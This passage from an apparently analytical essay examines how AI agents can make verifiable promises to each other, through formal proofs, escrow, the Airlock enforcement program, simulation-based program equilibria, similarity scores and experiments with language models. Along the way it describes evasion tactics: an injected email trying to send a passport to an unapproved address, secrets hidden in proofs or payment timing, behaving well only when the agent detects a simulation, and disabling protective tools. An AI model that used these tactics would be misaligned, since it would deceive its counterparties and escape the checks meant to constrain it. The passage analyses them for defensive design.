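How much this matters to A depends on the promise. "B's program sends the list only to approved addresses" is a claim about how a program handles symbols, but "No competitor learns who A's customers are" also depends on physical events, such as whether a technician photographs a screen. Other promises are even harder to verify because their terms are hard to define. In a discussion of Goldhaber and Omohundro's *Provably Safe AI* (2024), Dai imagines an AI system that uses a convincing but wrong philosophical argument to persuade someone to give up their goals. Dai asks how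 anyone could define whether that person has been "subverted" without first saying what their goals are. A promise by B not to manipulate A would raise the same problem whatever kind of system B was.

Omohundro replies that critics misread the claim. He argues that engineers should design systems whose safety they can prove, not that formal methods can guarantee any property someone wants. For example, nobody may be able to predict how long a program will take to solve a hard search problem, but an engineer can add a time limit and a safe fallback so that the program provably finishes on time.

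Hatfield-Dodds took Tegmark and Omohundro to be asking for DNA synthesis machines that verify whether a sequence is safe for humans, which would take "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". Omohundro answered, in a comment on Ammann's reply, that a biosafety board would draw up a list of permitted sequences and the machine would provably refuse all others. That is much more feasible, because the machine only has to compare symbols. The board still has to make the biological judgment, which the proof doesn't cover.

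Ammann also answers that a world model can be true without being exact. A model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees may be enough to prove that a machine won't overheat. The drawback is excessive caution. Ammann suggests screening viruses by checking whether any of their proteins could help them enter a human cell, and acknowledges that this test would also reject some useful gene therapies. In a comment on the same post, Hatfield-Dodds calls it "risible" to claim that such approximations can be both sound and informative, and adds that monitoring a system while it runs would be pointless if there really were a guarantee. The second objection goes too far, because the guarantee holds only if the model is right, and monitoring can reveal when it isn't.

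Dickson also read the proposals as guaranteeing a failure rate of zero. Martinez Suñe objects that the specification can include probabilities of harm. A might accept a probabilistic guarantee. With the payoffs used earlier, A gets 1 by keeping the file, 3 if it sends the file and B honors the promise, and 0 if B breaks it, so A gains on average by sending the file whenever the chance of B honoring the promise is above one third. If A's payoff from a leak were -100 instead of 0, the chance would have to be above 98%. In both cases A needs a probability it can believe, and nobody yet knows how to prove one for a promise that depends on a large model.

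Ammann concedes that the approach suits subjects that science understands well, such as electrical grids, but is a poor fit for chatbots or for problems that depend on what individual people do, because natural language is too open a domain for a formal definition of safety. Most of today's agents take their instructions in natural language.

### Evidence for and against

Part of the defenders' forecast has come true. Goldhaber and Omohundro wrote in 2024 that many researchers expected AI to prove theorems at the level of a human PhD in about two years. OpenAI has since verified the proof in a 166-page paper in Lean in 17 hours. Cook roughly estimates in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* that this would have taken people 132,800 hours. *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero, 2026) also describes using AI to complete proofs about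 cryptographic code in production use. But these results don't resolve Dickson's objection. Dickson had accepted that AI would help with proofs, but doubted whether it would help people model the world and specify what they want before it became dangerously capable.

A bet between Hatfield-Dodds and Goldhaber is more directly relevant. Goldhaber and Omohundro had proposed several projects, including a mechanical lock with a proof that nobody can pick it. Hatfield-Dodds staked $10,000 against Goldhaber's $1,000 that no such design, with at least three working copies, would exist by the end of 2026. If one does, experts have until the end of 2027 to pick it. By April 2025 Goldhaber put the chance of success below 10% because no relevant project had started, so his estimate reflects the lack of effort more than whether the lock is possible. A successful lock would show that a proof can establish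 something useful about a physical object, although one commenter had already asked whether an electronic key with adjustable cuts would count as a pick.

The other objections call for different evidence, and some of them would survive a complete change in how people build AI.

| Objection | Specific to today's methods? | Evidence that would bear on it |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can prove useful properties of a large model | Yes | Such a proof for a model in wide use, or an equally capable system made of readable code |
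| AI systems with different training can't judge each other | Yes | Tests of how well related and unrelated models predict each other's choices |
| Explaining past decisions doesn't verify the next one | Partly, since a short enough program can be both explained and verified | Predictions recorded in advance about an agent whose owner is trying to mislead the inspectors |
| An agent can prepare a breach before inspection | No | Reliable records of what the agent did earlier and which machines it could reach |
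| A proof covers only a model of the world | No | Failure rates of verified systems in use, and attempts at projects like the lock |

A would face the risks of hidden preparations and imperfect world models even if B were only ten lines of code. A can reduce both risks by asking for a narrower promise, such as one about a single account or tool. A narrower promise helps much less with opaque weights, because as long as B's model determines whether B keeps the promise, A has to predict what the model will do.

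## The case for verifying a small program that enforces the agreement

A needs to predict what B's model will do only if the model can break the promise. Ciliberto and colleagues would remove that ability by giving an enforcement program control of whatever is at stake. A and B then verify this short program instead of each other's models. Someone has to produce the proof, but one proof can serve every pair of agents that uses the same program.

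### Deposits and escrow

Escrow is money that a third party holds until agreed conditions are met. In the simplest version the third party is a program:

1. A and B agree on the program and on what counts as a breach.
2. Each pays a deposit into an account that only the program can draw on.
3. Each cooperates or defects.
4. The program returns the deposit of anyone who cooperated and keeps the deposit of anyone who defected.

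With a deposit of 3, the prisoner's dilemma from earlier becomes:

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **A defects** | 2, 0 | -2, -2 |

With a deposit of size d, defecting against a cooperator yields 5 − d and cooperating yields 3, so cooperating is better if d > 2. Against a defector, defecting yields 1 − d and cooperating yields 0, so d only has to be more than 1. Any deposit above 2 therefore makes cooperating better whatever the other side does. In the file job, where A moves first, only B needs to post a deposit, and the threshold is again 2.

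Verifying the program that enforces the agreement works even if B has no reputation. This is useful because an AI agent may have no lasting name to protect. Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) note in *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* that people can start and shut down AI agents at will.

Deposits work only if somebody can observe the breach. If A can prove a sale to the program with probability p, B expects to lose pd by selling, so the deposit d has to be more than 2/p. It has to be more than 4 if A can prove half of all breaches, and more than 20 if A can prove one in ten. If A never finds out, no deposit is large enough. A could improve its chances by adding a few invented customers to the list, with addresses that A monitors, because an advertisement sent to one of them would be evidence of a leak.

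But A could send the advertisement itself and accuse B. If the program pays forfeited deposits to the victim, A gets 3 from an honest job and then another 3 from the false accusation, so it may be safer for the program to destroy the money. B could also lose its deposit by mistake. If this happens with probability q when B keeps the promise, the condition becomes (p − q)d > 2.

### Smart contracts

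If A and B can't agree on who should run the escrow program, they can use a smart contract, which is a program run by the many computers that maintain a blockchain, a shared record of transactions. Once the conditions for a payment are met, neither A nor B can normally stop the payment.

*Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices* (Sun, Stephenson and colleagues, 2023) treats blockchains as a test of commitment under real incentives, because programs there compete for millions to billions of dollars. Some of the problems it describes don't appear in the payoff table. The operators who order transactions see each one before it takes effect, so they can simulate the outcome, insert a transaction of their own just before or after a trader's, and take part of the gain. Participants can also give a contract false information, and the contract will act on it. A blockchain can confirm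 that B paid a deposit, but it can't confirm that a customer list changed hands somewhere else.

Most systems in use in 2023 monitored participants and penalized breaches, because preventing breaches cryptographically was harder and slower. Sun and colleagues warn that penalties fail when a breach can occasionally pay enormously, and mention an exploit that caused a $20 million loss. B's deposit of 3 protects A only as long as selling the list is worth less than 6 to B, and A has to guess what a competitor would offer.

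### Proof-carrying code

A deposit can't undo a leak, so A may prefer a method that prevents the breach. George Necula developed one in the 1990s, called proof-carrying code:

1. The receiver of a program publishes a safety policy, for example that the program may not touch memory belonging to other programs.
2. The supplier writes the program, along with a proof that it meets the policy.
3. The receiver's checker confirms that the proof is valid for this program and this policy.
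4. The receiver runs the program only if the check succeeds.

For the file job, instead of A sending the list to B, B could send A a program with a proof that it writes nothing except the finished result. A would run the program on its own machine, so the list would never leave. *Proof-Carrying Code in the Matrix*, an essay about AI agents that trade code, imagines a market in which even competitors could buy skills from each other this way. A digital signature would tell A only where the program came from. The essay illustrates this limit with event-stream, a popular JavaScript package into which a new maintainer slipped a vulnerability that took effect only in particular circumstances related to bitcoin.

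The essay also compares proofs with sandboxes. A verified program needs no monitoring while it runs, whereas a sandbox that detects misbehavior can often only halt the program partway through its job. A sandbox also can't show that a program computes the right answer, and it usually doesn't block side channels, such as the time a computation takes, which can reveal secret data. A proof can cover both correctness and side channels, but only if the policy includes them. Most of the original work on proof-carrying code dealt only with memory safety.

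This suits B if the job needs only ordinary code. If the job needs B's model, B can't supply the proof and may not want to give A its weights.

### A proof for each action

Ciliberto and colleagues keep the supplied proof but apply it to one action at a time, so nobody has to prove anything about the model that chooses the actions. They call their enforcement program the Airlock. It works as follows:

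1. The parties sign a formal contract. It contains clauses that must hold at every moment, a goal that triggers payment, and usually a deadline. The Airlock takes custody of the money and documents.
2. The hired agent runs in a sandbox, where its only way to affect the outside world is through the tools listed in the contract.
3. Whenever the agent wants to use a tool, it attaches a proof that no possible result of doing so would break a clause.
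4. The Airlock works out for itself what the agent has to prove and checks the proof. It then either runs the tool or returns an error message.
5. If the agent proves that it has reached the goal, the Airlock pays it without asking the client. If the deadline comes first, the client gets a refund.

Besides the passport clause described earlier, their travel contract sets a budget of 2,000 euros and requires every hotel to have a rating of at least 7 out of 10 from an agreed AI model. The travel agency's agent tries to book a hotel that pays the agency a commission. The hotel has no rating yet, so the proof fails. The agent requests a rating and gets a 5. It asks again, and the Airlock returns the same 5 from its records. Later an email instructs the agent to send the passport to an unapproved address, and that proof fails as well. The Airlock doesn't have to detect the conflict of interest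 or the malicious email, because in each case the agent would have to prove a false statement.

Many of these proofs are short. The Airlock records the maximum cost of each booking before it asks the payment provider to authorize anything. After a booking of 900 euros, the agent can make another payment of up to q euros if it proves that 900 + q is at most the budget of 2,000. Late charges don't push spending over the budget, because the Airlock has already counted them.

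The Airlock also has to act between requests. Suppose an agent has 1,000 euros to spend on cloud computing, its jobs cost up to 60 euros an hour, and stopping them can take half an hour. To be sure of staying within the budget, the Airlock must begin the shutdown before the bill passes 970 euros.

Ciliberto and colleagues proved that the clauses hold at every moment for any agent, including a malicious one. The theorem assumes that the checker is sound, that the descriptions of the tools cover everything the tools can do, and that the agent has no other way to act. The parties also need attestation that the Airlock is running the agreed software. None of these assumptions is about the agent's intentions or abilities, which is the main attraction for A.

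The researchers have not yet measured whether agents can find the proofs in time, or whether the benefits justify the cost. Their paper covers one agent under one contract, and they leave agents that share resources to a second paper. A contract can also be wrong; for example, a travel contract might require a flight and a hotel but not require their dates to match. The researchers suggest that AI systems could look for outcomes like mismatched bookings before anyone signs.

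A related proposal, *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (2026), replaces the ordinary proof with a short cryptographic certificate, which the receiver can check without repeating the agent's computation or seeing all of its private data. This would help B if the proof depended on something B wanted to keep secret.

### Programs that negotiate for their owners

The theorems about FairBot don't cover B's agent itself, but the agent could write a much simpler program to negotiate on its behalf. For the simultaneous file swap, this could work as follows:

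1. A and B each write a short negotiator and submit it to a neutral machine, along with the file they are offering.
2. The machine gives each negotiator the other's code but doesn't show the code to A or B.
3. The negotiators analyze each other and decide whether to swap.
4. An enforcement program on the same machine releases the files if both agree.

The agents behind the negotiators can remain opaque. Step 4 is essential because without it, B could submit a cooperative negotiator and then ignore its decision. For a plain swap, the enforcement program could release both files or neither, so negotiators are more useful when terms such as the price are still open.

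An even simpler option is a mediator, a program with a published rule that chooses moves for anyone who delegates to it. Suppose the rule is to cooperate for both players if both delegate, and to defect for a player who delegates alone. If B delegates, A gets 3 by delegating and at most 1 otherwise. If B plays for itself, A gets the same payoff from delegating as from defecting. Delegating is therefore never worse than any other choice, and neither program has to read the other.

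### Experiments with language models

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested whether language models could play games in which programs read each other's code. They first gave the models 239 programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, most of them from long-running research on the game, and asked whether each would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time after the researchers removed comments and disguised the programs' names, and 84% of the time after they replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string. This shows real understanding of code, but an error rate of 12% would be high for an agent about to hand over a confidential file.

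In the main experiment, agents built on the model Kimi K2 wrote Python programs that received the opponent's source code as input. Each pair of programs played ten rounds, with the same payoffs as here. The agents then read each other's programs and wrote new ones, for ten generations in all. The researchers told some agents to maximize their payoff, some to do so without deception, and some to deceive where it helped. They also ran the experiment with a game in which players collect colored coins on a grid.

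The deceptive agents did not do much better than their opponents, although they and the plain maximizers moderately exploited the honest agents. In a simulation where more successful types became more common, either the honest or the deceptive type could take over in the prisoner's dilemma, depending on the starting mix. In the coin game, the plain maximizers always won.

It is unclear how much of the cooperation came from reading code. The programs inspected each other most in the first generation and much less afterwards. In the prisoner's dilemma, the agents turned to simple strategies such as tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move and works only because the game has several rounds. No program had to prove anything. Simulations by Duclaux and colleagues offer some indirect support for transparency, since cooperation increased as programs received more information about each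 other.

More recent experiments test enforcement directly. In *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), six models played four games with the same conflict between individual and joint interests, including a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. In some versions, the models proposed mediators or contracts with payments between players, voted on them, and played under the winning proposal. On the table's scale, 0% means that everyone defects and 100% means that everyone cooperates. The last column shows the result after a simulation in which better-performing models replaced worse ones.

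| Arrangement | Average payoff | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| Changing partners, with records of past behavior | 23–32% | not tested |
| Repeated play with the same partner | 59% | 99% |
| Mediator | 70% | 100% |
| Payment contract | 80% | 100% |

Mediators did worse than contracts at first, largely because two of the weaker models often failed to delegate. The last column is encouraging because competition usually makes cooperation harder to sustain. But the simulation enforced every contract perfectly, and A and B would have to arrange that enforcement themselves.

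Wyse and colleagues compared contracts written as code with contracts in ordinary language. Two copies of the same model had to cross a board by paying colored chips, and on some boards each player needed two chips from the other. Without a contract, the players could promise to pay for each other's moves, but across all boards they broke 32% of these promises, either by choice or because they had run out of chips. A code contract transferred the chips automatically and cut a player's score to zero if that player couldn't pay. With a contract in ordinary language, another AI model read the negotiation at each turn and decided whether the agreement covered the move.

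On the boards where the players depended on each other, both finished 61% of the time without a contract, 79% with a contract in code, and 46% with one in ordinary language. The two kinds of contract covered about the same number of moves, usually fewer than the players needed. But players with a contract in ordinary language then arranged fewer extra trades, often because they believed the contract was already enough. The result favors code, although most of the models played each board only once and stronger models have since appeared. It also shows that an agreement can work exactly as written and still leave out something both sides need.

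### The file job in a sandbox

For the file job, the enforcement program would run on a neutral machine and hold both A's list and B's payment. B's agent would work in a sandbox on that machine, where it could read the list and send its result only to A. The program would block all other connections, so B would never have its own copy of the list to delete. At the end, the program would pay B and erase the sandbox.

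This fails if B's model runs on a provider's server. Ciliberto and colleagues say the parties must either accept the provider as a recipient of the list or run the model on a protected machine. A smaller leak is possible through the Airlock's log of accepted requests and proofs, which both parties can read. An agent that had seen the list could hide customer names in a proof, so the contract would have to keep the log from B's owner here. B's agent could also leak information by choosing when to claim its payment. The choice of one minute in a day carries about ten bits, enough to identify one customer in a thousand. The program could prevent this by always paying at a fixed time.

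Enforcement programs suit promises about actions that have to pass through the program and that it can judge from its own records:

| Promise | What the program must control | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Pay B when the result passes an agreed test | The money | The test accepts poor work |
| Spend at most 2,000 euros | Every means of payment | The payment provider exceeds its limits |
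| Show the list only to approved recipients | Every copy and every connection | A side channel, or a recipient that passes it on |
| Delete the list after the job | All storage that the agent can use | A copy made before the list reached the program |

Most of these are promises that something will never happen. The Airlock can guarantee that the travel agency's agent never goes over budget, but not that the family gets its trip. If the contract sets a deadline, the Airlock can also guarantee that it will start either the payment or the refund by then.

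Effort is much harder to enforce. The program can check that B's result includes all of A's customers, but not that B did its best. A and B could agree to accept an AI model's verdict as final, as the travel contract does with hotels, but B might then work on impressing the model instead of doing the job well. Good faith is no easier to enforce, since B can favor its owner's products whenever several choices satisfy the contract. The program can enforce forgetting only in part, because it can erase the agent's notes in the sandbox but not what the model's provider has stored or what B's owner has learned elsewhere.

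### Breaches outside the program

An enforcement program binds B only if B has to go through it. If the travel agency's agent could also pay hotels directly, it could overspend even if every proof it gave the Airlock was valid. The same problem can affect the tools that protect a proof checker. In *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026), AI agents write verified checkers in a system that assumes any agent may try to cheat, and a specification joins the trusted base only after human review. But the protective tools run under the same operating-system account as the agents, so an agent might be able to disable them deliberately.

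B's owner may have other options that no sandbox can block, such as buying the list from a former employee of A. If B has promised not to contact A's customers, the owner could start a second agent that never signed the contract. Companies could also use deposits to enforce price-fixing agreements. Ciliberto and colleagues suggest requiring approval or disclosure for some contracts.

They also point out that complete isolation isn't always necessary. An agent can keep direct access to a service if the proofs account for everything it could do there. For the risks that remain, the parties can record who is responsible and agree on compensation in advance. This is easiest with money, because B can't spend funds that only the program can release. It is harder with A's customer list, because a single copy outside the program defeats the agreement.

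## The case for accepting evidence weaker than proof

When no program can control everything at stake, A has to judge B itself, but it may not need a proof. In Filan's interview *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (2026), Oesterheld, who has worked on program equilibria for years, asks which programs anyone could prove things about in practice. He and Filan both read the theorems about FairBot as a model of agents that have good beliefs about each other, whether or not those beliefs come from proofs. If this reading is right, we need to know how good the beliefs have to be.

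### How reliable an inspection has to be

Suppose A inspects B before sending the customer list. The inspection could be a set of tests, a look at B's internals or a survey of earlier clients, as long as it ends in either an alarm or no alarm. If there is an alarm, A keeps the file and each agent gets 1. Let d now be the probability of an alarm when B plans to sell the list, and f the probability of a false alarm when B is honest. B's owner can then expect:

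- from a cheating program, 5(1 − d) + 1d = 5 − 4d
- from an honest program, 3(1 − f) + 1f = 3 − 2f

An agent gains nothing by cheating if its expected payoff from cheating, 5 − 4d, is at most its expected payoff from honesty, 3 − 2f, where d is the share of cheats that inspection catches and f is the share of honest agents it wrongly flags. This means d must be at least 0.5 + 0.5f. An inspection that never flags an honest agent only has to catch half of the cheats. If it wrongly flags one honest agent in five, it has to catch 60%, because false alarms make honesty less rewarding.

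The same condition applies to the simultaneous file swap if the alarm is public and both agents defect when they hear it. If only A hears it, an honest B that A has wrongly flagged still sends its file and gets 0 instead of 1, so d must be at least 0.5 + 0.75f.

The required d rises quickly with the payoff from cheating:

| Payoff from cheating | No false alarms | f = 0.1 | f = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
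| 5 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.75 |
| 11 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| 101 | 0.98 | 0.982 | 0.99 |

If selling the list is worth 101 to B, the inspection has to catch at least 98% of cheats even if it never raises a false alarm. False alarms matter much less at these stakes. A could use an inspection that rejects half of honest agents, provided it misses no more than one cheat in a hundred.

A could also combine inspections. Suppose each of two inspections catches 90% of cheats and wrongly flags 10% of honest agents. If their errors are independent and A acts on either alarm, together they catch 99% of cheats and wrongly flag 19% of honest agents, which is good enough for the bottom row of the table. But similar inspections may well miss the same cheats.

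B's owner can also choose how to cheat, so d has to be the detection rate for the cheat most likely to succeed. If a tool catches 99 out of 100 known tricks and B's owner knows the remaining one, d is zero. The detection rate of present tools on ordinary test cases may therefore be of little use in predicting how often they would catch an owner who has studied them.

Some agents will cheat even when they don't gain by it, perhaps because of a mistake or a malicious instruction. An inspection can still help A by filtering them out. Suppose only 20 of every 100 agents offering to do the job are honest. That is below the one-third chance A needs, so A shouldn't send the file to an agent picked at random. If d is 0.8 and f is 0.2, 16 honest agents and 16 cheats pass the inspection. Half of the agents that pass are honest, so A gains on average by hiring one of them. But if a leak would give A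 a payoff of -100, A needs a chance above 98% that the agent is honest, and an inspection with the same rate of false alarms would have to catch about 99.6% of cheats.

### Running the other agent

A can inspect B without understanding its weights by running a copy of B and watching what it does. This is straightforward in the file job, because B's behavior doesn't depend on a prediction about A. In the simultaneous swap, two programs that did this to each other would never finish. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, solves this by having the program occasionally cooperate without looking. In Python it would look roughly like this, where `EPSILON` is a small probability, written ε below:

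```
def play(opponent):
    if random() < EPSILON:
        return "cooperate"
    return opponent(play)
```

The last line runs the opponent's program against this one and copies its move. Suppose both owners submit this program and ε is 0.1. Each program then has a 10% chance of cooperating at once and otherwise runs the other. The chance that this is still going after 100 runs is about 1 in 38,000, and the chance that it never ends is zero. The average number of runs, including the first, is 1/ε, or 10 here. The innermost run returns "cooperate" and every run above it copies that move, so both programs always cooperate. Oesterheld compares this to tit-for-tat, with the immediate cooperation standing in for the first round.

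A program that always defects gets 5 with probability ε and 1 otherwise. In effect, Oesterheld's program is an inspection with d = 1 − ε and no false alarms, so any ε up to one half would deter this opponent. An opponent that defects at random is harder to deter, because it may cooperate in the simulation and then defect in the real game. In a version of the game where a lone defector gets 4, two copies of Oesterheld's program are in equilibrium if ε is at most 2/3 (Oesterheld 2022, *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*). With the payoff of 5 used here, this limit falls to 1/3.

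No value of ε works when the payoff for defecting alone is 6 or more. For example, if that payoff is 101 and ε is tiny, an opponent that cooperates about half of the time averages about 26, compared with 3 for honest cooperation. This is because about a quarter of the time it cooperates in the simulation and then defects in the actual game.

Unlike FairBot, the program works even if B is a neural network that nobody can interpret. Oesterheld proved that it also cooperates with DUPOC and CIMCIC, which search for proofs. PrudentBot needs a small change before the two will cooperate, because it requires a proof that its opponent defects against DefectBot, and Oesterheld's program cooperates with DefectBot with probability ε.

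Like FairBot, the program also cooperates with CooperateBot, which it could have exploited. Oesterheld isn't sure how bad this is. An owner who understands the game might sometimes submit CooperateBot and sometimes a program that cooperates only with programs that cooperate with CooperateBot. Defecting against anything that looks like a CooperateBot would then be risky.

Running time is a more practical concern. A smaller ε leaves less room for exploitation but requires more runs. If ε is 0.01 and each run takes an agent ten minutes, a decision takes nearly 17 hours on average. Filan calls the repeated back-and-forth a little wasteful. Oesterheld answers that a clever compiler could recognize the pattern and skip to the result. That seems feasible for four-line programs but much less so for agents that contain a language model.

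### More players and shared randomness

With three players, A's program would have to simulate both B and C. Each run would then start two more with probability 1 − ε, and if ε is below one half, new runs would start faster than old ones end. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, solve this by giving every program the same list of random numbers:

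1. The program counts how many numbers come before the first one below ε.
2. If there are none, it acts at once.
3. Otherwise it simulates all the programs, including itself, giving them the same list with one or more numbers removed from the front.
4. It then chooses its move based on what they did.

All the simulations share one countdown, so they are certain to end. They also give each program a history to react to, as if the players had met many times before.

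Cooper and colleagues proved that such programs can sustain any achievable outcome of the original game that gives each player more than the others could limit it to, including mutual cooperation when a lone defector gets 101. The programs can detect and punish a simulated opponent that uses its own random numbers, which removes the advantage of defecting at random. A program that always defects would still get 1 + 100ε, so ε has to be at most 0.02, and the imagined history will be about 50 rounds long on average.

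Without a shared list, no program that relies only on simulation can sustain all of these outcomes. In an example Oesterheld gives in the interview, C defects with a small probability, using its own random numbers. A and B each simulate C with different numbers, so A's simulation may show a defection when B's doesn't. If it takes both of them to punish C, C can often defect without being punished.

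### When a simulated agent notices

An agent that knows it is in a simulation can behave well there and cheat afterwards. This can't happen in the model used by Cooper and colleagues, because a simulated program receives the same kind of input as a real one and can't tell whether another program is running it. An AI agent in practice might detect the simulation from a wrong clock, a payment account that doesn't respond, or a customer list that looks invented.

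Suppose B recognizes a simulation with probability r and cheats whenever it doesn't recognize one. Oesterheld's program then catches B with probability (1 − ε)(1 − r). If ε is 0.1 and B gets 5 from cheating, A can tolerate an r of up to about 0.44. If B gets 101, A can tolerate an r of no more than 0.02, even when ε is almost zero.

But B's uncertainty can also help A. If B can't tell tests from real jobs, it risks getting caught every time it cheats, so A could make its real jobs look more like tests. This doesn't help if the copy A runs isn't the program that B will use.

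### Agents that resemble each other

A may also have reason to trust B because the two are alike. Many agents use one of the same few models, and an agent's own likely choice is some evidence of what a similar agent will do. Let b be the probability that if A switches from cooperating to defecting, B does the same. Switching gives A 5(1 − b) + 1b = 5 − 4b on average, and cooperating gives it 3, so A does better by cooperating if b is above one half. This is the same threshold as for an inspection without false alarms, because B's matching defection lowers A's payoff as much as an alarm would.

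Philosophers disagree about whether A should reason this way. A's choice is evidence of what B will choose, but doesn't cause it. Evidential decision theory takes such evidence into account, while causal decision theory ignores it and recommends defecting however similar the two agents are.

*Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2022) avoids this dispute by considering the owners, who choose what to submit. In its simplest example, each owner picks a threshold, and their agent cooperates if the reported difference between the two agents is at or below it. The reported difference is the gap between the thresholds plus a random error between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each agent.

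If both owners pick 1, both agents always cooperate. Suppose B's owner lowers its threshold to 0.75. B now cooperates half the time, and the gap also reduces A's cooperation to 75% of the time. In the version of the game where a lone defector gets 4, B's average payoff falls from 3 to 2.75. With the payoff of 5 used here, it would rise to 3.125, so the owners would need a measure that reacts more strongly to differences between their agents.

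With a suitable measure, a single number describing how similar two agents are can support every cooperative outcome that full access to each other's code supports, while letting the owners keep their code secret. Full access also allows many equilibria, some of them very bad for one side. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that in games like the prisoner's dilemma, under some conditions on the measure, the best equilibrium based on similarity gives both players the same payoff.

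They also trained neural networks on a more complex version of the dilemma. The networks first learned to cooperate with copies of themselves and defect against random networks, and then took turns adapting to each other. In 26 of 28 runs they settled into partial cooperation, and the average payoff over all 28 was a little more than halfway from mutual defection to full cooperation. Another 26 runs skipped the first stage and generally ended in mutual defection, so ordinary training is unlikely to produce this kind of cooperation by accident.

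Language models can respond to similarity without special training. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) told nine models how similar they were, on a scale from 0 to 100%, to the other player in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. Six of the models always defected at 0% and switched to full cooperation between 60 and 80%. GPT 5.4 mini defected even at 100%, often reasoning that it had no control over the other player's choice. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most often at 80% and not at all at 100%.

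The same experiments show that such a signal can easily mislead agents. Some scores supposedly came from comparing random die rolls or coin tosses, which would reveal nothing about how the other player behaves. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 responded to these scores anyway. DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 31B mostly recognized them as noise, but still cooperated about 25% and 67% of the time, respectively, when the score reached 100%. B's owner might therefore get A to cooperate just by reporting a high number.

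Kundu and colleagues also calculated real similarity scores from the models' answers to existing tests. With scores based on moral dilemmas or personality questions, the models achieved about 72% of the possible gain from cooperation, roughly what mediators achieved in *CoopEval*. With scores based on a very difficult knowledge test, the models almost always defected, because their answers differed so much. But when models saw each other's answers and reasoning on that test and judged the similarity themselves, they rated it high and cooperated much more.

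Even an accurate high score may not protect A. Two agents are exact copies only if they have the same model, harness and instructions, and B's owner could add an instruction to sell the list after B takes the tests.

### Replacing code with numbers

The programs in the FairBot theorems follow written rules, not trained weights. Todorov, ten Napel and Müller (2026), in *Parametric Open Source Games*, ask when training leads to cooperation if each player's behavior can depend on the other's weights. In their simplest model, A has one number, x, and B has one number, y. A cooperates with probability

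> σ(x + γy)

and B with probability σ(y + γx). The function σ turns any number into a probability, with larger numbers giving higher probabilities and 0 giving one half. The coupling γ measures how strongly each player responds to the other's number. If γ is zero, each ignores the other.

Each player repeatedly changes its own number slightly in whichever direction raises its own payoff. Suppose both start near 0, where each cooperates about half of the time. If A raises x a little, two things happen:

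- A cooperates more often, which costs it 1.5 per unit of added probability.
- B cooperates more often too, by γ times as much, which gains A 3.5 per unit.

Raising x therefore benefits a player if 3.5γ is more than 1.5, that is, if γ is above 3/7, or about 0.43. Below that threshold, both players drift towards defection. If a lone defector gets 101, the threshold rises to 99/103, or about 0.96, so each player has to respond to the other's number almost as strongly as to its own.

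This threshold applies only to the direction of learning near the starting point. At a coupling of 0.7, learning leads towards cooperation, but full cooperation isn't an equilibrium. Each agent's number can range from -5 to 5. If A switches from 5 to -5 while B stays at 5, A cooperates only 18% of the time, B still cooperates 82% of the time, and A's payoff rises from 3 to about 3.9. At a coupling of 1.5, B would react strongly enough that this switch would lower A's payoff, and full cooperation is an equilibrium.

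Todorov and colleagues also added a small neural network to the formula and let the players learn the coupling along with everything else. Players that started with a coupling of 1.5 ended up cooperating, but players that started with no coupling did not reliably do so. As in the experiments on similarity, cooperation was possible, but players trained selfishly needed help to reach it.

These experiments were tiny. The simple model had two players with one number each, and 10 or 20 random starting points per setting. The neural version gave each player a network with four hidden units (23 adjustable numbers) and had five runs per condition. In the simple model, the formula fixes how B's number affects its behavior, so A can tell what any change would do. If B had billions of weights, A would have to work that out.

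## How much work it takes to prove a program correct

A has to rely on evidence weaker than proof mainly for B's model. B's harness and any enforcement program are ordinary code, and people have known for decades how to prove things about such code. The main obstacle was cost. Proofs about a program of ten thousand lines could take a team of specialists years, and nobody would pay for that to protect one customer list. In 2026, AI agents wrote proofs about programs of similar size in weeks.

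Engineers often compare verification projects by their proof-to-code ratio, the number of lines of proof per line of code. The ratio is easy to misread, because projects differ in what they prove and in which lines they count.

### seL4

A kernel is the part of an operating system that has full control of the hardware. seL4 is a microkernel, which provides only basic mechanisms such as passing messages, separating programs' memory and controlling access. According to Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind it, seL4 had 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly when the group first verified it. The proof took about 200,000 lines of Isabelle, or roughly 3,500 printed pages. It covered 7,500 lines of the C code and left out the assembly and the code that starts the machine.

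Klein, Andronick and colleagues, in *Provably Trustworthy Systems*, explain how the proof connects three descriptions of the kernel:

1. An abstract specification describes everything a user of the kernel can observe, including what happens after an error.
2. An executable specification adds the details of the design.
3. The C code is the kernel itself.

The team proved that the C code does only what the executable specification allows, and that the executable specification does only what the abstract one allows. This result, called functional correctness, let the team prove many more properties about the short abstract specification and carry them over to the code. Later proofs of this kind showed that a program can't change or read data without permission. The team also connected the C code to the binary, the machine instructions that the processor runs, so nobody has to trust the compiler.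 These additions brought the proof to more than 600,000 lines.

Published figures for the work of proving seL4 correct range from 11 to 25 person-years, mostly because they count different things. The 25 includes design, documentation, coding and new research. Klein and colleagues put the verification alone at about 20 person-years over four years. *SafeJIT* (Ebner, 2026) divides those 20 into about 11 for the proof of seL4 itself and the rest for frameworks and tools. *Fast, Secure, Adaptable* (Heiser, Velickovic and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar figure of about 12 person-years for 8,500 lines of code, at an estimated $350 a line, or about $3 million in total. Trustworthy Systems expected a repeat to take less than 10 person-years, including design and coding.

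Klein and colleagues concluded that this already cost less than full certification for the most critical software. It still cost about five times as much as good ordinary engineering.

### CompCert

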